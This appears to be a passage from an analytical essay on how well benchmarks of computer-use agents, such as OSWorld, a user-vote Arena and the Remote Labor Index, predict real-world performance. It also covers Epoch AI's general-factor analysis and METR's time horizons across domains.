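1. The user chooses Windows or Ubuntu and sets up the desktop, for example by uploading a file or opening a website.
2. The user writes a task, such as posting a CV from the desktop to the "Jobs" channel in Slack.
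3. Two anonymous agents attempt it on identical virtual machines.
4. The user watches both recordings, marks each attempt as correct or incorrect, and votes for one agent or a tie. Only then does the site reveal which agents they were.

The team converted the votes into ratings, using a model in which the difference between two agents' ratings determines how often one beats the other. With *E* for a rating,

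P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_B − *E*_A)/400)).

Claude Sonnet 4, rated 1167, should therefore beat OpenAI's Operator, rated 1064, in about 64% of comparisons. After filtering, the data contained 2,201 votes from 1,058 users on 12 agents. Five of the agents also had OSWorld results that the team used for comparison:

| Agent | Arena rating | Attempts marked correct | Arena rank among the five | OSWorld rank among the five |
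|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% | 2 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 35.8% | 5 | 5 |

Only two neighboring agents change places in this table, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9, although Wang and colleagues describe the ranking reversals as striking. One of the paper's figures puts Operator above UI-TARS in the Arena, which would lower the correlation to 0.7. The disagreement with web benchmarks is larger. WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web both rank Claude 3.7 Sonnet below Operator and UI-TARS, but users preferred it to both.

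CoAct-1, which can run code as well as click, shows the clearest mismatch between OSWorld scores and user ratings. Its developers reported 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified, the best result at the time, but users marked only 41.8% of its attempts correct. It received only 110 votes, but an 18-point difference is too large to be mostly chance.

Wang and colleagues give several reasons for the differences. The users' tasks covered more subjects, and the instructions were short (about 17 words on average) and often vague. CoAct-1 did well on technical jobs such as debugging, but it often wrote code for tasks that a few clicks would have completed. Correctness influenced users' votes most, but users also cared about how an agent worked and sometimes preferred one that failed after sensible progress. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many.

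Epoch AI regards vague instructions as a problem for interpreting OSWorld, because a model's score may rise when it gets better at guessing what the task's author meant. In the Arena, guessing well or asking the user is part of the task. A benchmark with precise instructions measures skill with the software more cleanly, but it may predict user satisfaction less well.

The team also divided 1,000 tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in both groups, while UI-TARS did better on the OSWorld-like tasks. This is some evidence that UI-TARS was specialized, much as EvoCUA seemed to be in SoftwareGym. Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that fixed benchmarks often overestimate agents' performance, but ratings cannot establish this because they only compare agents with one another. If every agent became half as successful on unfamiliar tasks, the ratings might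 barely change.

Preference votes have other limits. Users judged recordings of the screen, so they could miss a mistake inside a saved file, and the recordings did not show what went wrong when CoAct-1's code failed. Three people who independently labeled 100 recordings agreed fairly well on which agent was better (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement) and on correctness (0.78). About three quarters of the users were paid participants who had to supply a task, and the tasks people invent for a study may differ from those they would delegate at work.

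The Arena results suggest that OSWorld scores can distinguish strong agents from weak ones on other everyday tasks, but cannot reliably rank closely matched agents. All 12 agents date from 2024 or 2025, and the leading agents' OSWorld scores are now so close that the benchmark may rank them even less reliably.

### Paid projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale AI, contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. The work includes product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and web applications. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the freelancers spent an average of 29 hours on a project and charged about $600. Human judges compare the agent's files with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

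In the current setup, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent gets a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It is a coding agent with an added tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing, so it can use both commands and the graphical interface. A second agent critiques the output until it approves the work or the budget runs out.

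Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page, lists results on both this index and OSWorld 2.1, an updated version of OSWorld 2.0:

| Model | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks, partial score | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 20.8% |

Opus 5.5 is only two points behind Fable 5.2 on OSWorld, but it completed about half as many freelance projects to a professional standard as Fable 5.2 did. It is almost eight points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld, but the two are level on the projects. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, but these results show that models with similar scores on a computer-use test can differ greatly in professional work.

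Part of the explanation is the choice of measure, because one serious flaw may lower an agent's partial score only slightly but lead a client to reject the whole project. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more generally that a small gain in a benchmark score can reflect a very large one in capability, or the reverse. For example, a two-point gain near the top of OSWorld may represent much more progress than a two-point gain in the middle.

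Two tests of professional work can also give different results for the same models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, where GPT-6.2 Astra's partial score was 5.5 points above Fable 5.2's and 5.2 points above the older GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 were therefore only 0.3 points apart, although Fable 5.2 scored twice as high on the Remote Labor Index. The comparison is imperfect because the leaderboard excluded nine of Fable's 122 tasks, in which a different model had taken over. Still, professional work evidently requires several abilities that do not improve together.

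The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when the benchmark came out, and some of the improvement since then came from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had a one-hour limit and little of the software they needed. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the developers had fixed much of this, so better conditions alone don't explain the later gains. The rise from 17.9% to 41.3% between two versions of Fable better indicates how quickly the models themselves improved.

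Even a perfect score would not mean that agents could take over these professions, because every project comes with a clear brief and the necessary files, and the agent delivers once, without discussing drafts with the client. Brand and Burnham expect that if agents score highly, people's work will shift towards delegating tasks and checking results, as has already happened in programming.

### Length, quality and unfamiliarity

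A low score on the Remote Labor Index does not show that agents struggle with unfamiliar tasks, because the projects are difficult in other ways too. One project is to redesign a client's engagement ring with a different stone and deliver a 3D model and realistic images. Asking for a matching set of ten pieces would make the job longer. Requiring settings that a jeweler could manufacture would demand higher quality. Requiring a design program released last month would make the job unfamiliar. An agent could cope with any one of these changes and fail at the others.

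Brand and Burnham's comparison of three benchmarks shows how little length explains by itself:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Documents and research from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly design, video and audio | 29 hours | 4% |

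APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three benchmarks, but agents did not score highest on it. Experts wrote its tasks to be hard for AI models and added many irrelevant files for the agent to search through. The three benchmarks also grade differently, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

The same is true within the Remote Labor Index, where the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken the freelancers and found that agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. Current models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music, even when a professional could do it quickly.

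The models the Center examined most closely often had problems with quality. Claude Fable 5, which scored 15.8%, produced a much better ring than earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. An automated judge missed so many such flaws that it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human judges. The judge had to open the 3D file and look around to discover that the bathroom didn't match the picture, which requires some of the same computer skills as the job itself.

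Unfamiliar software probably mattered less. The desktop includes Blender, GIMP and LibreOffice, which all have years of public tutorials. Some projects may be harder because agents have to use less capable substitutes for Photoshop and other commercial programs that do not run on Linux, but difficulty caused by weaker tools is poor evidence of how well a model adapts.

### One general factor

Statistics seem to support the claim that scores reflect a general ability, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI used rank correlations to measure how similarly pairs of benchmarks, from a set of 17, order the same models. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

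Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the fewest dimensions that summarize the scores. The method gives each benchmark *j* a weight *w*ⱼ and calculates a combined score for each model *i*,

*C*ᵢ = Σ *w*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ, with Σ *w*ⱼ² = 1,

where *x*ᵢⱼ is the model's score on the benchmark after adjustment. It chooses the weights so that the combined scores vary as much as possible between models. It then repeats the process for the variation that remains.

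The first component accounts for about half the variance, and all the weights Epoch AI lists for it are positive, so it resembles a general ability. Twelve benchmarks of science, mathematics, programming and reasoning make up 80% of the sum of its squared weights, and OSWorld is not among them. OSWorld matters more in the second component, where its weight of 0.35 contributes about 12% of the sum of squares. Epoch AI calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models. Models score higher on it if they are good at agentic tasks, which require many actions, and lower if they are good at visual tests and the hardest mathematics.

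OSWorld scores in this data therefore reflected one company's priorities as well as general ability. But the second component was only borderline significant. Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which could make the benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

Release dates may account for much of the first component. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a set of models from different years will show high correlations even if developers improved each ability separately. Suppose that two scores each have a part that rises with the release date, with a variance of 3, and an unrelated part with a variance of 1. Their correlation is then

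3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75,

which is close to Epoch AI's median, although among models released on the same day it would be zero. Epoch AI itself warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of dates tend to show higher correlations.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but companies have the money to train models on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but only the deep world gives reason to expect a model with high scores to do well on tasks its developer never trained it for.

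Epoch AI considers the Claudiness component weak evidence for the contingent world. It sees somewhat stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on specialized training data. It proposes checking whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark correlate with the general factor, but outsiders can rarely tell what is unusual for a given model.

Training experiments avoid part of this problem because the researchers know what they added. In the results described earlier, transfer to held-out programs was weak in CUA-World, though that seems to depend on the particular setup. Transfer was strong in SoftwareGym, but its invented programs had familiar functions. Neither result is consistent with all improvement being general, or with none of it being general.

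The general factor also summarizes what models can do at one point in time, so it doesn't measure learning. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities there are. A model could score high on the general factor because its developer trained it on many kinds of tasks, and still be slow to learn a new program. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a test of learning because it counts the actions a model needs to master each game.

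### Time horizons in different domains

A single general ability would not necessarily produce equal performance everywhere. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has measured how unequal it is using the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this to nine existing benchmarks with a logistic model, which, leaving out a correction for guessing, is

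P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(*h*/*t*))),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* the model's horizon, and β how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With METR's typical value of β = 0.6, doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

In early 2025 the leading models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, science questions and contest mathematics. Their horizons in computer use, measured on OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter and were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. METR suggested that inaccurate clicks might explain the lag on OSWorld, but doubted that they could explain the one on WebArena, where agents could work from a page's code.

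METR considers the OSWorld estimate very uncertain because it had only overall scores for that benchmark and had to assume the value of β. It also found that human-related measures of a task's size do not always predict difficulty. Success barely depended on video length in tests of video understanding, or on the price of a job in a test of freelance programming. A time horizon would also mean little for the Remote Labor Index, where results were flat.

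A rough calculation suggests that the gap persisted into 2026. If every OSWorld 2.0 task had taken a person the median 1.6 hours, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate of 20.6% would give a horizon of about 20 minutes under METR's formula. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that its software estimates are unreliable above 16 hours. A software horizon of 16 hours would be about 50 times as long as the 20 minutes for computer use. The same calculation gives about an hour for Claude Fable 5.1, though Anthropic had modified the tasks.

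We can't tell from the similar growth rates whether the world is deep or contingent, because developers could have invested in all these domains at once. Since the levels differ, a model that can finish a day's programming may still fail at a ten-minute job in a graphical program. Even within software, METR says its horizons correspond to what a new employee or outside contractor could do, because experienced staff know their projects far better than anyone reading a task description for the first time.

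### Missing experience and misread images

In *Computer Use: Modern Moravec's Paradox* (2025), Yu Su, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, explains why computer use might lag behind mathematics and code. Su compares this to the older observation that algebra was easier for machines than seeing and walking. Mathematics and code follow formal rules, but each program has its own conventions. One shop asks for an address before payment, and another asks for it afterwards. The same item is an issue in one project-management tool, a ticket in another and a card in a third.

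People learn such things by doing them and rarely write them down. Su's extreme example is Amazon's cloud console, whose hundreds of services combine into thousands of workflows and take professionals months to learn. The internet contains the finished products of this work, such as reports and papers, but few records of the steps behind them. An agent also lacks the user's history, such as which brands they buy and where they keep their files. Su doubts that a single fixed model could capture all of this and thinks agents will have to keep learning as they work.

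*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

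This does not mean that poor vision causes 73% of failures in computer use. Each question required a single reply, with no program to operate. The percentage also depends on how many of the questions involved images, and Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, and it is less open to the last objection because it established independently of models' results that its 2,876 visual questions were easy for people.

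Both explanations have some support from computer-use agents. The small model in OSExpert improved greatly after exploring a program, which fits Su's argument, but it also had fewer screens to interpret because it replayed saved steps. The failures to check results in Dong and colleagues' audit could have either cause, because an agent that misreads the screen cannot check its work properly. Epoch AI's second component is evidence against vision as the main limit, at least for models up to 2025, because the Claude models that excelled at OSWorld were relatively weak on visual tests.

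When an agent fails in an unfamiliar program, researchers could test whether poor perception is the cause by seeing if it improves with an accurate text description of every screen, and whether missing experience is the cause by seeing if it improves with practice. GPT-4o did far better with text descriptions in the OpenApps follow-up, which suggests that perception was the larger problem for that model in 2025. Current models see much better, so missing experience may now account for a larger share of failures in unfamiliar software.
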